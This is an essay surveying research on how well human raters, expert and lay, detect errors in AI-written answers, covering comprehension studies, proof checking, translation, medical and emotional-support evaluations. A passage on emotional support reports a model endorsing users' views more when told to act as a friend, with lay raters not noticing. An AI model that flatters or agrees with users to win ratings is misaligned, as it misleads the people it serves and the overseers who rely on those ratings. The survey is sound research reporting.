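Glenberg and Epstein (1987), in *Inexpert calibration of comprehension*, had students of physics and music theory read 16 texts from the two fields. Surprisingly, they found that the more courses students had taken in a field, the worse they were at telling which of its texts they had understood.

Glenberg and Epstein claimed that students who have studied a subject more judge their understanding of texts about it less accurately. In *Expertise and the Illusion of Comprehension*, Jee, Wiley and Griffin (2006) counted over 100 citations of that claim and showed that the evidence for it was thin. Glenberg and Epstein had estimated how much each extra physics course changed the accuracy of students' self-judgements. The estimates were −0.117 for physics texts and +0.012 for music texts. The two estimates differed significantly from each other, but Glenberg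 and Epstein didn't report whether −0.117 differed significantly from zero, as the claim requires. They had also measured comprehension of each text with a single true-or-false question.

Jee and colleagues ran a new version with 98 students and five questions per text, and measured the students' knowledge of baseball with a 45-item questionnaire. Students who knew more about baseball understood the baseball texts better (a correlation of 0.61) and predicted higher scores (0.54). But they were no better at telling which baseball texts they had understood. That ability averaged 0.18 and was almost unrelated to knowledge (−0.076, not statistically significant). Knowledgeable students did come closer to predicting the number of questions they would get right (0.25).

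Knowledge makes readers more confident, largely with good reason, but it doesn't seem to help them identify which texts in their own field they have misread. On average, the students expected to answer 2.5 of the 5 questions on each baseball text correctly and answered 3.1, so the study doesn't support the idea that non-experts always overestimate themselves.

Glenberg and Epstein also found that students' confidence was a good guide to which of the two fields they understood better. People seem to know roughly which subjects they know well. An evaluator who knows no astrophysics can probably be trusted to say so, as one of the Google raters did. She is much less likely to notice one misleading paragraph in a medical answer that she otherwise follows.

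### The easiness effect

If readers notice that they have not understood a text because it is difficult, simple writing could make them less likely to notice. Scharrer, Bromme and colleagues (2012), in *The seduction of easiness*, studied whether the way a text presents science affects how far laypeople rely on their own evaluation of it. In a later experiment, *When science becomes too easy*, some participants read articles written for the public and others read articles written for experts. According to Times Higher Education's *Public more likely to ignore experts if science is too easy*, those who read the simpler articles trusted their own judgement more and had less desire to consult someone more knowledgeable. The researchers call this the easiness effect, and suggest that a simplified account can leave readers feeling they have a fairly complete picture.

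Scharrer, Bromme and colleagues (2021) found that easy texts made non-experts rely more on their own judgment only when the text's claim agreed with their prior beliefs. A claim they disagreed with seems to have reminded them of the limits of their knowledge, as a difficult text does. The screening paragraph gives a layperson neither reminder, because it is easy to read and most people expect a 99% accurate test to be right 99% of the time.

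Not every study finds the effect. *Jargon avoidance in the public communication of science* describes an online survey in which 1,192 people read a text with varying amounts of jargon. Less jargon did not produce the expected harm, and it led readers to think better of the author's integrity and benevolence. One possible reason this result differs from the others is that articles for experts and for the public differ in much more than jargon. Still, a null result from a survey of this size is a good reason not to assume that every clearly written AI answer makes its evaluators overconfident. Plain writing helps readers who know little to understand a correct text, but it may also make some of them less likely to ask for help with a wrong one.

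### Knowing what something does

People also overrate how well they can explain things. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published a series of experiments on this "illusion of explanatory depth" in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their method. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as a zip and a can opener. For four of these, they wrote a step-by-step causal explanation, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. When they rated themselves again, their ratings fell.

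People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of national capitals, film plots, or procedures such as cooking pasta. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people confuse knowing what a device does with knowing how its parts produce the result. A reader may know that warfarin is a "blood thinner" and that another drug can interfere with it, and feel that this is enough to judge the sentence about dosage. She would discover that it isn't if she had to write down each step of what happens to the warfarin after fluconazole blocks the enzyme.

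Rating interfaces seldom force evaluators to notice that they have not understood a text, though some ask them to justify their choices. This raises the question of how much a justification reveals about the evaluator's understanding.

### Do a rater's reasons show understanding?

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) borrows a method from psychology in which experimenters secretly switch what a person has chosen and ask her to explain the choice. In the original experiment, people chose between photographs of faces and noticed only 13% of the switches. This failure to notice is called choice blindness.

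Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. Each compared 20 pairs of AI responses from a public set of conversations that Anthropic had collected for RLHF. After some of the choices, Wu showed participants one response on a new page, labeled as their selection, and asked them to justify choosing it. Four times per participant, it was the response they had rejected. The page did not show the other response or whether the participant had chosen A or B.

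Participants reported only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 people reported none. Wu used language models to sort the written reasons by the response each one drew on, and checked the results by hand.

| What the written reason contained | Number of swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A statement that this was not the chosen response | 18 | 9% |
| Details from the response they had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
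| Details from the response they had rejected | 42 | 21% |
| General praise that could fit either response | 71 | 35.5% |

In one case, the question was why Lucifer is called the morning star, and the participant chose an answer that traced the name to the planet Venus. The page then displayed the rejected answer, which said that Lucifer is a planet and the brightest object in the sky after the moon and sun. The participant praised this answer as "specific and accurate", citing the line about brightness.

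The 91% figure does not estimate how many ratings are wrong, because real rating systems do not swap answers and every participant had made a genuine choice before the page changed. In about a third of the swaps, people gave reasons that matched their real choice, so they may have remembered it and barely looked at the page. Nine people who had reported no swaps described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards, though Wu argues that unreported swaps would corrupt the training data whether or not people had privately noticed them. Wu also did not measure what participants knew about the subjects, so the experiment can't show whether experts would have done better.

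The swap experiment is better evidence about the reasons people give. When people did not report a swap, their justifications were indistinguishable from ordinary ones in length and writing time. In 42 cases, people gave specific, relevant reasons for an answer they had just rejected. A developer who reads that an answer "provides a clear list of steps" learns that the answer contains a list, but learns little about why the rater preferred it or whether the steps are right.

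A reader can write such a reason from the textbase alone. A reason that uses relevant knowledge the answer did not supply would be stronger evidence of understanding. For example, "The dose is wrong, because CYP2C9 breaks down warfarin and blocking it leaves more in the blood" would be hard to write without a situation model of what happens to the patient. Even then, the reason shows that the rater could judge the answer, but something else may have decided her rating.

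### Making the gap visible

The simplest safeguard is to give raters a button marked "I cannot tell". The findings on self-judgement suggest that it would work best for whole subjects that raters know they don't understand, which GlobalLogic once let its raters skip, and would miss many errors in subjects they think they know. Some evidence suggests that abstention can identify difficult comparisons, but it comes from AI judges. *Trust or Escalate* (2024) tested a system that declines to choose between two responses when its confidence is low. On average, 81.5% of human annotators sided with the majority on the comparisons it declined, compared with 90.2% on those it judged. Abstention is therefore a useful sign that people disagree, but it could miss a misconception that everyone shares.

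Asking evaluators to rate their confidence in each verdict takes little effort, but the average correlation of 0.24 suggests that these ratings would only weakly distinguish good verdicts from bad ones.

People judge their own understanding much better when they first have to recall what they read. *Teachers' monitoring of students' text comprehension* describes earlier experiments in which adults listed keywords for each text some time after reading it, and only then judged how well they had understood it. Gamma rose from 0.27 to about 0.70. A gamma of 0.70 means that in 85% of pairs, people had better understood the text they felt surer of. The delay matters, and it would be awkward for a rater with 15 minutes per response. Giving a step-by-step explanation, as in Rozenblit and Keil's experiments, needs no delay. People rated their understanding lower afterwards, but that doesn't by itself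 show that they could then tell right answers from wrong ones.

A short knowledge test avoids relying on readers' judgement of their own understanding. Jee and colleagues' questionnaire predicted who would understand the baseball texts, and the vocabulary test in *How Much Knowledge Is Too Little?* identified pupils who would probably struggle with texts about ecosystems. Tenaha O'Reilly, who led that study, told the Association for Psychological Science that language-processing software makes it possible to measure such knowledge quickly. A developer could ask raters a few questions on a subject before sending them AI-written answers about it, and send those answers to someone else if a rater scored badly. Both studies measured comprehension, however, and a test that predicts who will follow a text may be worse at predicting who will catch its errors. The physicians who mistake a test's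 detection rate for the chance of illness would presumably do well on a medical vocabulary test, so the test would need a question about base rates to reveal the gap in their knowledge.

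## What do experts catch in technical text that novices miss?

Checking a text takes more than knowing its vocabulary. To find out what else it takes, researchers have given the same technical material to experts and to novices, people who have begun to learn a subject but have little experience of it. Most of the novices in these studies were studying the subject at university. Many evaluators of AI-written text know less than these students did.

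### Sorting by principle

In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) gave 24 textbook problems to eight advanced physics doctoral students and eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics. Without using pencil or paper, the participants grouped the problems they would solve in similar ways, then explained their groupings.

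The undergraduates and the doctoral students both made between eight and nine groups on average, but they grouped the problems differently. All eight undergraduates put together two problems about rotating discs, and seven put together two about blocks on sloping planes. The doctoral students matched problems that looked nothing alike. Six of the eight paired two problems because both can be solved with the conservation of energy, and six paired another two because both can be solved with Newton's second law. The doctoral students also took longer, at 45 seconds per problem compared with 30 for the undergraduates.

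For a second study, Chi and colleagues wrote 20 problems in which the objects and the principles varied separately. One undergraduate labelled two of them "conservation of energy" because their wording was about energy, although solving both mainly required conservation of momentum. A physics professor, who had already thought about how to solve the problems, sorted all but one of the 20 as the researchers had. If the undergraduate had been rating an AI's solution to one of the momentum problems, he would probably have thought it looked right if it was full of energy terms.

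These studies are small, and the difference between experts and novices is probably less sharp than they suggest. *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices* (Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre) found that experts mostly judged by principle but did worse when problems were similar on the surface. *Categorization of Mechanics Problems by Students in Large Introductory Physics Courses* (Mason and Singh) gave a version of the sorting task to three classes and reported results that contrast with the original ones.

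### Chunks and expectations

Chi and colleagues connect the experts' skill with research on chess. William Chase and Herbert Simon argued in 1973 that strong players remember positions well because they have stored many familiar arrangements of pieces. Memory handles each arrangement as a single item, which psychologists call a chunk. A pharmacist who remembers "fluconazole raises warfarin levels" as one chunk has more room in short-term memory to examine the "so" in the warfarin sentence.

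Readers who recognise a familiar type of problem also know what to expect. Chi and colleagues cite a finding that college students can sometimes identify the type of an algebra problem from its first phrase. The words "a river steamer", for example, suggest a comparison of speeds upstream and downstream. A student who anticipates this comparison will also expect to find the speed of the current, and may notice if it is missing.

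In the same way, a statistician reading the screening paragraph would expect a base rate and could see that it was missing before she calculated anything.

*Proof, Validation, and Trains of Thought* (Selden and Selden, 2000) describes a check that mathematicians make when a proof about every number x introduces x with "Let x be a number". They make sure that x has not already appeared in the proof, because an earlier use could bring in an assumption that holds only for some numbers. Some checks like this happen outside the reader's main focus of attention.

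### Students checking proofs

Checking proofs is a more direct test of the ability to find errors than sorting problems is. A short proof can be checked without outside documents, so a wrong verdict on one is unlikely to come from an access gap.

Selden and Selden (2003), in *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, interviewed eight American undergraduates early in a course on writing proofs. Each read four short arguments that earlier students had written for the theorem that if n² is a multiple of 3, then n is a multiple of 3. Only one is a valid proof. The students thought aloud as they judged each argument, then went back over all four.

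Of the 32 first verdicts, 15 were right, 8 were wrong and 9 were "unsure". Selden and Selden describe this as roughly what chance would produce. That is a little harsh, because "unsure" is not a mistake and 65% of the 23 definite verdicts were right. Still, someone guessing on those 23 would do at least as well about one time in ten, so the result is weak evidence of skill.

By the end of the interviews, 26 of the 32 verdicts were right. The interviewer, who also taught the course, never told students which arguments were proofs, but students could have taken some of the questions, such as whether they had finished, as hints. Still, the students learned little new mathematics in that hour, so some of their first mistakes seem to have come from stopping too soon. More time and prompting might correct similar mistakes by evaluators.

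The students were better at finding small slips than faults in the structure of an argument. Five of them objected to notation such as n² = 9n² in the messiest argument. Another argument correctly begins by supposing that n² is a multiple of 3, but then states that n = 3m, which is what it has to prove. From there it shows only that n² is a multiple of 3, so it proves the converse of the theorem, that if n is a multiple of 3, so is n². Four students accepted this argument on first reading, and one later wrote that it was "the easiest for me to understand". The only two who recognised the converse were the two who had proved the theorem themselves at the start of the interview.

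Evaluators can also reach a correct verdict without understanding why it is correct. *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?* (Weber, 2008) describes an earlier study in which 6 of 13 mathematics students rejected a flawed proof, but only two had a sound mathematical reason. A developer who collected only the verdicts would have counted all six as good evaluators.

### The unstated reason

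One of the arguments in Selden and Selden's study consists of little more than three lines:

1. n² = 3x, where x is a whole number.
2. So n × n = 3x.
3. So 3 divides n.

The first two lines don't explain why the third is true. If 3 is replaced with 4, the reasoning stays the same but the conclusion is false. For example, when n is 2, n² is a multiple of 4 but n is not. The step works for 3 because 3 is prime, and a prime number that divides a product must divide one of the numbers multiplied. To check the argument, a reader has to notice that the third line needs a reason, work out the reason, and decide whether it holds.

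In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, Inglis and Alcock (2012) studied how people judge proofs. They showed six arguments, including those four, to 12 research mathematicians and 18 first-year mathematics students at a British university. Eye-tracking cameras hidden under the screen recorded where each person looked. Readers had no time limit and marked each argument valid or invalid.

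| Argument | Mathematicians who accepted it (of 12) | Students who accepted it (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| Clear mistake: muddled odd and even cases | 0 | 9 |
| Clear mistake: proves the converse | 0 | 11 |
| Clear mistake: false claim about primes | 0 | 8 |
| Open to dispute: proof by contradiction | 7 | 11 |
| Open to dispute: the three-line argument | 5 | 4 |
| Open to dispute: integral of 1/x | 6 | 11 |

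Every mathematician rejected all three arguments that contained clear mistakes. The students accepted them in 28 of 54 cases (52%). The groups' total reading times did not differ significantly, so longer reading doesn't explain the mathematicians' better performance.

When reading proofs, students spent 55% of their time on formulae and mathematicians 45%. Both groups spent about the same number of seconds on the formulae, but the mathematicians spent longer on the words, which contain most of a proof's explanation of how its statements are connected. Mathematicians also moved their eyes from one line to another about 79 times per proof, compared with 53 for students. Most of the extra movements were between neighbouring lines, which suggests that the mathematicians were looking for the reason that linked one line to the next.

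Inglis and Alcock tested that explanation on the argument about primes. The argument depends on the claim that every number leaving remainder 1 when divided by 4 has a prime factor that also leaves remainder 1. The number 9 is a counterexample, because its only prime factor is 3. The researchers decided which steps between lines needed an unstated reason, then counted how often readers looked back to the previous line and forward again. Mathematicians did this 14.9 more times at steps that needed a reason than at steps that didn't, and students did it 5.0 more times.

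This test is less convincing than it looks because six of the eight steps needed a reason and two did not. People who went back and forth more often at every step would therefore also show a larger difference. The greater number of eye movements between neighbouring lines is firmer evidence, though they can't show what a reader was thinking.

Experts cannot always accurately report how they check a text. Mathematicians in Weber's study said they first skim a proof for its overall structure. But in Inglis and Alcock's eye-tracking study, mathematicians had typically used half their reading time before they first looked at the last line. One of them said afterwards that she usually scans a proof first, but her eye movements showed that she had not. Longer proofs may call for a different approach, but if a developer bases instructions for evaluators on experts' descriptions of how they work,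 those descriptions could be inaccurate.

### Where experts disagree

The mathematicians agreed about the arguments with clear mistakes but not about the other three. Five of the 12 rejected the proof by contradiction, which Selden and Selden considered the only valid one of their four arguments. Some complained about its style. The mathematicians split evenly on the argument about the integral of 1/x, and one worried about "a lot of assumptions sort of hidden under the hood".

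Students rejected the three-line argument more often than mathematicians did (14 of 18 versus 7 of 12), though the difference was not statistically significant. Perhaps some mathematicians supplied the missing reason so easily that they did not count its absence as a flaw. An expert evaluating an AI's answer might likewise approve an explanation with a gap that its intended reader could not fill.

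Disagreement might also mean that some mathematicians had overlooked a problem that others saw. Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013) tested this in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs* by asking 109 research mathematicians to judge one proof from undergraduate calculus. The mathematicians disagreed substantially, and applied mathematicians accepted the proof more often than pure mathematicians. Most of those who accepted it kept their verdict after seeing an objection that other mathematicians had raised. The mathematicians seem to have had different standards for how much a proof may leave out.

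Mathematicians disagree about some proofs, but their judgement isn't arbitrary. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians about five arguments and found strong agreement that the typical ones were valid. They disagreed about a visual argument and a computer-assisted one, and they knew that colleagues might see those two differently.

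In interviews for *The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof*, nine mathematicians judged identical arguments differently depending on whether they thought a student or a fellow mathematician had written them. An AI-written proof fits neither description, so graders need a rule about which flaws to forgive. Scientific American describes a team whose paid experts spent two days grading AI-written proofs and counted a proof as basically correct if its flaws were minor and easy to repair. Some answers were still borderline. When qualified graders apply different standards, the gold label depends partly on which experts the researchers asked.

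### When experts miss errors

Inglis and Alcock's mathematicians answered one question about each of six short texts. Reviewers of a scientific paper or a computer program have much more to search and may not know what kind of error to look for.

Schroter and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?*, planted nine major and five minor errors in each of three medical papers and sent them to 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a medical journal. On the first paper, reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors, or 29%. Training made little difference, and reviewers found an average of 3.0 on the third paper.

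Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues (2013), in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known security flaws. Nobody found all seven, and developers with more experience were not reliably more accurate. Those who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones. Everyone in the study could program, so the results don't show how non-programmers would do. They suggest that years of experience are a poor way to choose among people who already have the basic knowledge.

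### Ten scientists and their own papers

Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, studied experts under conditions that should have made checking as easy as possible. Ten scientists and engineers, with 10 to 45 years of research experience, each chose three papers they had written. In a two-hour session, they asked an AI 12 questions about those papers and judged its answers. They had the knowledge and access they needed to check them.

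The scientists first thought aloud freely. They compared answers with the papers, paid close attention to numbers and technical terms, and tried to find the system's limits. One had written deliberately misleading questions, and another had written a question that was partly easy and partly very hard. Sometimes they reconsidered a verdict because their own question might have been ambiguous.

All ten scientists found answers that misinterpreted a paper, and eight found answers that missed its main point. Several of these errors would have been hard for an outsider to see. When one scientist asked what a diffractive optic is, the AI named several processes, including reflection, refraction and absorption. The scientist objected that such a device works by diffraction, as its name suggests, and not by those processes. Another asked how a safety system helps during "nominal operation". The AI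 tried to answer but missed that this safety system works only in a crash, which is not nominal operation.

Only one of the ten scientists deliberately checked whether the citations were correct. Others found false ones by chance, such as when one noticed mistakes in their own name. The researchers suggest that the scientists did not know how often language models invent citations, and that checking takes too long in a timed session.

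The scientists then answered a checklist of 34 questions about specific kinds of error. The number who reported invented citation details rose from one to eight according to the paper's table, though only five appear in its text. The checklist always came second, so some of the increase may have come from looking again. The scientists also found the checklist tiring. The system used Mixtral-8x7B, a small model from 2023, and current models would make a different mix of errors. But a better model would not remove the scientists' blind spot, and they might check its citations even less if they trusted it more.

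### What knowledge adds to care

Martin-Boyle and colleagues think software could find errors such as invented citations, references to nonexistent pages and wrong notation by comparing an answer with its source or with a digital library. They expect software to have more trouble finding invented technical content, missed main points and misread questions. A similar division applies to human evaluators, as examples from their study and the proof above illustrate.

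| Error | Example | What an evaluator needs to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented citation | Wrong author names for a real paper | A search |
| Reference to nothing | Page 13 of a 10-page article | The source |
| False claim that information is missing | Results "not provided", though a table gives them | The source |
| Answer to a different question | The uses of a device, when the question was how people make it | Care |
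| Missed main point | Limits of a method, without the exponential growth behind them | Subject knowledge, or a close reading of the source |
| Wrong mechanism | A diffractive optic that works by absorption | Subject knowledge |
| Unstated reason that fails | 4 divides n², so 4 divides n | Subject knowledge |

Evaluators can miss even errors that careful reading alone would catch, as readers in Glenberg's experiment missed many of the contradictions. The ability to search also does little to help an evaluator who sees no reason to use it.

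One answer in the study contained both kinds of error. A scientist had asked about "BVI noise", the sound of a helicopter's rotor blades meeting the swirling air that other blades leave behind. The system expanded BVI as "Boundary Value Problem" instead of "Blade Vortex Interaction". A careful non-expert might notice that "problem" doesn't begin with I, and a search would give the right name. The answer then discussed monopole terms, but BVI noise involves dipole terms. Both are mathematical descriptions of how something produces sound, and a reader who had corrected the name could still accept the wrong description.

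## How far apart are expert and non-expert ratings of AI-written text?

Experts find errors that novices miss, but this would matter less for rating if the combined answers of several non-experts matched an expert's. On simple tasks they often do. Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008), in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, used Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people known as crowd workers are paid small sums for short tasks. The workers did five labelling tasks: judging which emotions a text expresses, how similar two words are, whether one sentence follows from another, which of two events came first, and which meaning of a word a sentence uses. On all five, their labels agreed closely with those of experts.

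Combining people's labels helps when they make different mistakes, but not when most of them share a misconception, so the benefit depends on what they know. Anyone fluent in English knows enough to tell which meaning of "bank" a sentence uses.

### Better text, weaker ratings

Early language models made mistakes that any reader could see, such as broken grammar and sentences that contradicted each other, but these became rare as the models improved. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) asked 780 crowd workers whether stories, news articles and recipes came from a person or a machine. The workers were right 57.9% of the time when the machine was GPT-2, released in 2019, and 49.9% of the time when it was GPT-3, its successor, which is no better than chance. They were equally confident in both cases, choosing "definitely" for about half of the texts.

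The study had no expert group, and it tested whether workers could spot machine-written text, not how they judged its quality. The reasons workers gave for their answers are more relevant to rating. In a sample of 150, comments on form, such as spelling and style, were nearly twice as common as comments on content. Showing workers three practice texts with explanations raised their accuracy at spotting machine-written text only to 55%.

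*Are Experts Needed in Human Evaluation?* (Reiter, 2023) describes a study in which therapists and laypeople rated AI-written "reflections", in which a therapist restates what a client has said. The two groups' ratings of how acceptable the reflections were had a correlation of 0.74 for GPT-2 and 0.44 for GPT-3. Reiter suggests that GPT-3's faults were subtler, or that its fluency misled the laypeople. The correlation could also have fallen without laypeople judging any worse if GPT-3's reflections were more alike in quality, because small differences are harder to rank.

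Both groups also rated the same therapist-written reflections lower when they appeared among GPT-3's reflections than among GPT-2's. The drop was considerably larger for laypeople, so their ratings depended more on what else they had just read.

### Crowd workers and professional translators

Translation provides a much larger comparison. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) re-examined results from WMT, an annual competition for translation software. Professional translators marked every error in the translations as major or minor. A major error usually took five points off the score, and a minor one took off one point.

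For Chinese to English, the competition's crowd workers ranked a human translation last of the nine they scored, while the professionals ranked it above every machine translation. Across all the systems, the crowd workers' ranking correlated negatively with the professionals' ranking.

Part of this difference arises because the competition's crowd workers did not see the Chinese text. They compared each translation with another English translation, so they could mark down a correct translation for being worded differently. Freitag and colleagues also ran a fairer comparison, in which crowd workers and another group of professionals saw the source text and used the same scale from 0 to 6. These are some of the average scores for English to German.

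| Translation | Crowd workers | Professional translators |
|---|---|---|
| Best human translation | 5.31 | 5.16 |
| Human paraphrase, worded as freely as possible | 5.04 | 4.32 |
| Best machine translation | 5.11 | 3.95 |
| Worst machine translation | 4.85 | 3.32 |

The crowd workers got much of the ranking right but scored everything around 5. Their scores covered a range of 0.46 points, compared with 1.84 for the professionals. They rated the best machine translation above the free paraphrase, while the professionals did the opposite. Freitag and colleagues conclude that crowd workers prefer literal translations, which are easier to check.

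Squeezing scores together does less harm than putting them in the wrong order. With enough ratings, a developer could still rank the best and worst translations correctly from the crowd's scores, but more ratings would not correct the crowd's preference for literal wording.

### Long answers in seven fields

An evaluator needs to know some medicine to judge an explanation of blood clots. For *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) hired 13 experts in biology, physics, chemistry, economics, law, technology and history, each with at least a bachelor's degree in their field. The experts compared 140 pairs of answers to questions from Reddit, choosing either between a human answer and one by GPT-3 or between two human answers. They spent 15 to 30 minutes on each question and gave 260 judgements, explaining their choices.

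Xu and colleagues compared 50 of the experts' explanations with 50 that crowd workers had written about answers from WebGPT, an earlier OpenAI system. The experts mentioned factual accuracy 36 times and the crowd workers 20 times. Completeness decided the experts' choice 12 times and the crowd workers' 6 times. Crowd workers more often based their choice on whether an answer was short or contained specific details. The two groups cared equally about whether an answer was easy to follow.

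One expert objected to an answer that described blood thinners as breaking down clots, which they do not do. A reader who knows warfarin only as a "blood thinner" would have no reason to question that description.

The comparison probably exaggerates the difference between experts and crowd workers. The two groups judged answers to different questions, and the experts' explanations were about three times as long, which left more room to mention accuracy. The crowd workers could consult source documents and mostly checked whether the documents supported a statement. This let them check some facts without subject knowledge, but it did little to help them notice what an answer had left out.

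The experts often disagreed with one another. Xu and colleagues measured this with kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Agreement between experts, measured by kappa, was 0.40 in economics, 0.50 in physics, 0.52 in biology and 0.65 in history. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. If experts choose each answer about half the time, they agreed on 70% to 83% of pairs. A non-expert who agreed with an economist on 70% of pairs would therefore have matched the economist as often as a second economist did.

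Sachdeva, Song and colleagues (2024) ran a larger study of the same seven fields, with 698 questions and answers by GPT-4. On a similar measure of agreement, experts scored 0.59 in law, 0.36 in biology and 0.01 in physics. The physics score is weak evidence that physicists disagree in general, because the researchers measured agreement on only about 15% of the questions, or about 14 in physics, and the physicists in the earlier study had reached 0.50. Neither study had laypeople judge the same legal or scientific answers, so neither shows how much worse they would have done.

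### Medical answers

For *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) recruited 300 laypeople for three experiments of about 100 people each. The researchers took 150 questions from a website where doctors answer the public and had a language model answer them too. Four physicians then judged whether each AI answer was accurate, answering "yes", "maybe" or "no". By their combined verdicts, 56% of the AI answers were of high accuracy and 44% of low accuracy.

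In the second experiment, 96 participants rated answers without knowing who had written them. They found the low-accuracy AI answers about as valid, trustworthy and complete as the doctors' answers, and were about as willing to follow them. They rated the high-accuracy AI answers significantly above the doctors'.

One patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, because the usual cause is a collapsed lung, and the treatment is a tube that drains the air around the lung. The AI said the surgery might help but that this was "not guaranteed". A reader who doesn't know that subcutaneous emphysema is different from the lung disease emphysema could easily mistake the AI's caution for good judgement.

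These results are weaker evidence than the paper's title implies. An answer counted as low accuracy if three physicians chose "maybe" and the fourth chose "yes", so some of these answers may have been acceptable. The doctors' answers were an odd standard because some were hastily typed and participants in the first experiment found them slightly harder to understand. Since only the accurate AI answers clearly beat the doctors', laypeople may have had some sense of which AI answers were better.

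In the first experiment, participants rated their understanding of accurate AI answers at 4.53 on a scale from 1 to 5, and their understanding of inaccurate ones at 4.56. How well they felt they understood an answer did not indicate whether physicians would accept it.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models. Five physicians and ten laypeople each rated 90 answers by three models to 30 medical questions from Reddit.

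| Average rating, from 1 to 5 | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini Pro 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (physicians) | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| Completeness (physicians) | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
| Trustworthiness (laypeople) | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Clear steps to take (laypeople) | 4.36 | 3.87 | 3.65 |
| Ease of understanding (laypeople) | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |

The best and worst models were 0.54 points apart in physicians' accuracy ratings and 0.15 apart in laypeople's trust ratings. Laypeople separated the models by 0.71 points on whether the advice gave clear steps, and ranked them in the same order as the physicians did. Afolabi and colleagues' description of the lay ratings as uniformly favourable with little separation therefore fits the ratings for trust but not those for clear steps. For ease of understanding, laypeople ranked the models in the reverse order, so a developer who trained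 on that rating alone would favour the model that physicians considered least accurate.

The groups also answered different questions. Laypeople rated trustworthiness, which the survey defined for them as whether an answer "sound[s] reliable and believable", so they could correctly report that a wrong answer sounded reliable.

Agreement on individual answers varied by model. The correlation between laypeople's trust and physicians' accuracy ratings was 0.47 for Gemini, 0.12 for Claude and 0.03 for ChatGPT. Even these need care, because both panels' ratings were noisy. Their reliability was 0.49 for physicians and 0.50 for laypeople, where 1 would mean that a new panel of the same size would rank the answers identically. Noise lowers any correlation between two sets of ratings, and the highest that one could expect here is about

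√(0.49 × 0.50) ≈ 0.49.

Gemini's 0.47 is therefore close to the best possible result. ChatGPT's correlation is much lower, but it comes from only 30 answers, so the true value could plausibly be between about −0.3 and 0.4.

### Emotional support and abuse

In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues avoided the problem of different questions by giving experts and laypeople nearly the same checklist. They used GPT-5.6 to answer Reddit posts by people who were upset or wanted advice, and sorted what the answers did into three kinds of behaviour. If a woman writes that her sister missed her birthday out of selfishness, an answer can soothe her by saying that this must have hurt, reframe the event by suggesting another reason for the absence, or endorse her view by agreeing that the sister is selfish.

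Two clinically trained raters and 94 laypeople looked for these behaviours, with about three laypeople rating each answer. Both trained raters found a form of endorsement in 30 cases, and a majority of the laypeople found it in 18 of them (60%, 95% confidence interval 42% to 75%). Where both trained raters agreed that it was absent, laypeople agreed 86% of the time. Laypeople noticed 86% of the soothing that the trained raters had found, but also reported soothing in 41% of the cases where the trained raters had found none.

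Laypeople missed 40% of the cases that both trained raters recognised, which is a substantial gap, and combining several lay verdicts did not close it. But endorsement was hard for the trained raters too. Their agreement with each other (kappa) was only 0.40 for endorsement, compared with 0.80 for soothing. Laypeople's average ratings of endorsement agreed with the trained raters' average at 0.41, about as well as the trained raters agreed with each other. Averages are less noisy than individual ratings, so the similar figures don't show that a layperson rates as well as a clinician, but they do show that the trained raters' verdicts were an uncertain standard.

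Chi, Ganesan and colleagues also told the model to answer as a friend or as a therapist. It endorsed more and reframed less as a friend, but laypeople found the two roles almost equally helpful, at 2.87 and 2.78 out of 4. They may have been right, since agreeing with someone who has been treated badly can be good support. But a helpfulness rating doesn't measure how often a model agrees with its users.

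*Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues, 2026) examines AI advice for people whose partners use technology to spy on or control them. The researchers, two of whom work directly with survivors, checked 268 answers from four models against trusted sources and found 86% inaccurate, incomplete or unsafe to some degree. In 21 answers, a model recommended a VPN for problems such as spyware or a hijacked account. A VPN hides a device's internet address but does nothing about spyware already on the phone.

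The researchers then asked 114 survivors how confident they would be in following such advice and how difficult they would find it. Survivors' ratings did not differ significantly between flawless and flawed answers. They felt most confident about Aimee, a chatbot built for victims of abuse, which had the highest share of answers the researchers considered unsafe (74%). GPT-4o had the lowest share (54%), but survivors' confidence in the two models did not differ significantly.

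This comparison included only 22 flawless answers, so it could easily have missed a real difference. Someone may also feel confident about following incomplete advice, or find perfect advice too expensive. The survivors had relevant knowledge of their own. They said 72 times that they feared a step would provoke their partner, and the researchers had independently marked 80 failures to warn about this. None of the researchers had experienced such abuse, and they let the survivors judge whether advice was practical because they did not consider themselves the experts on that question.

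### Experts can be swayed too

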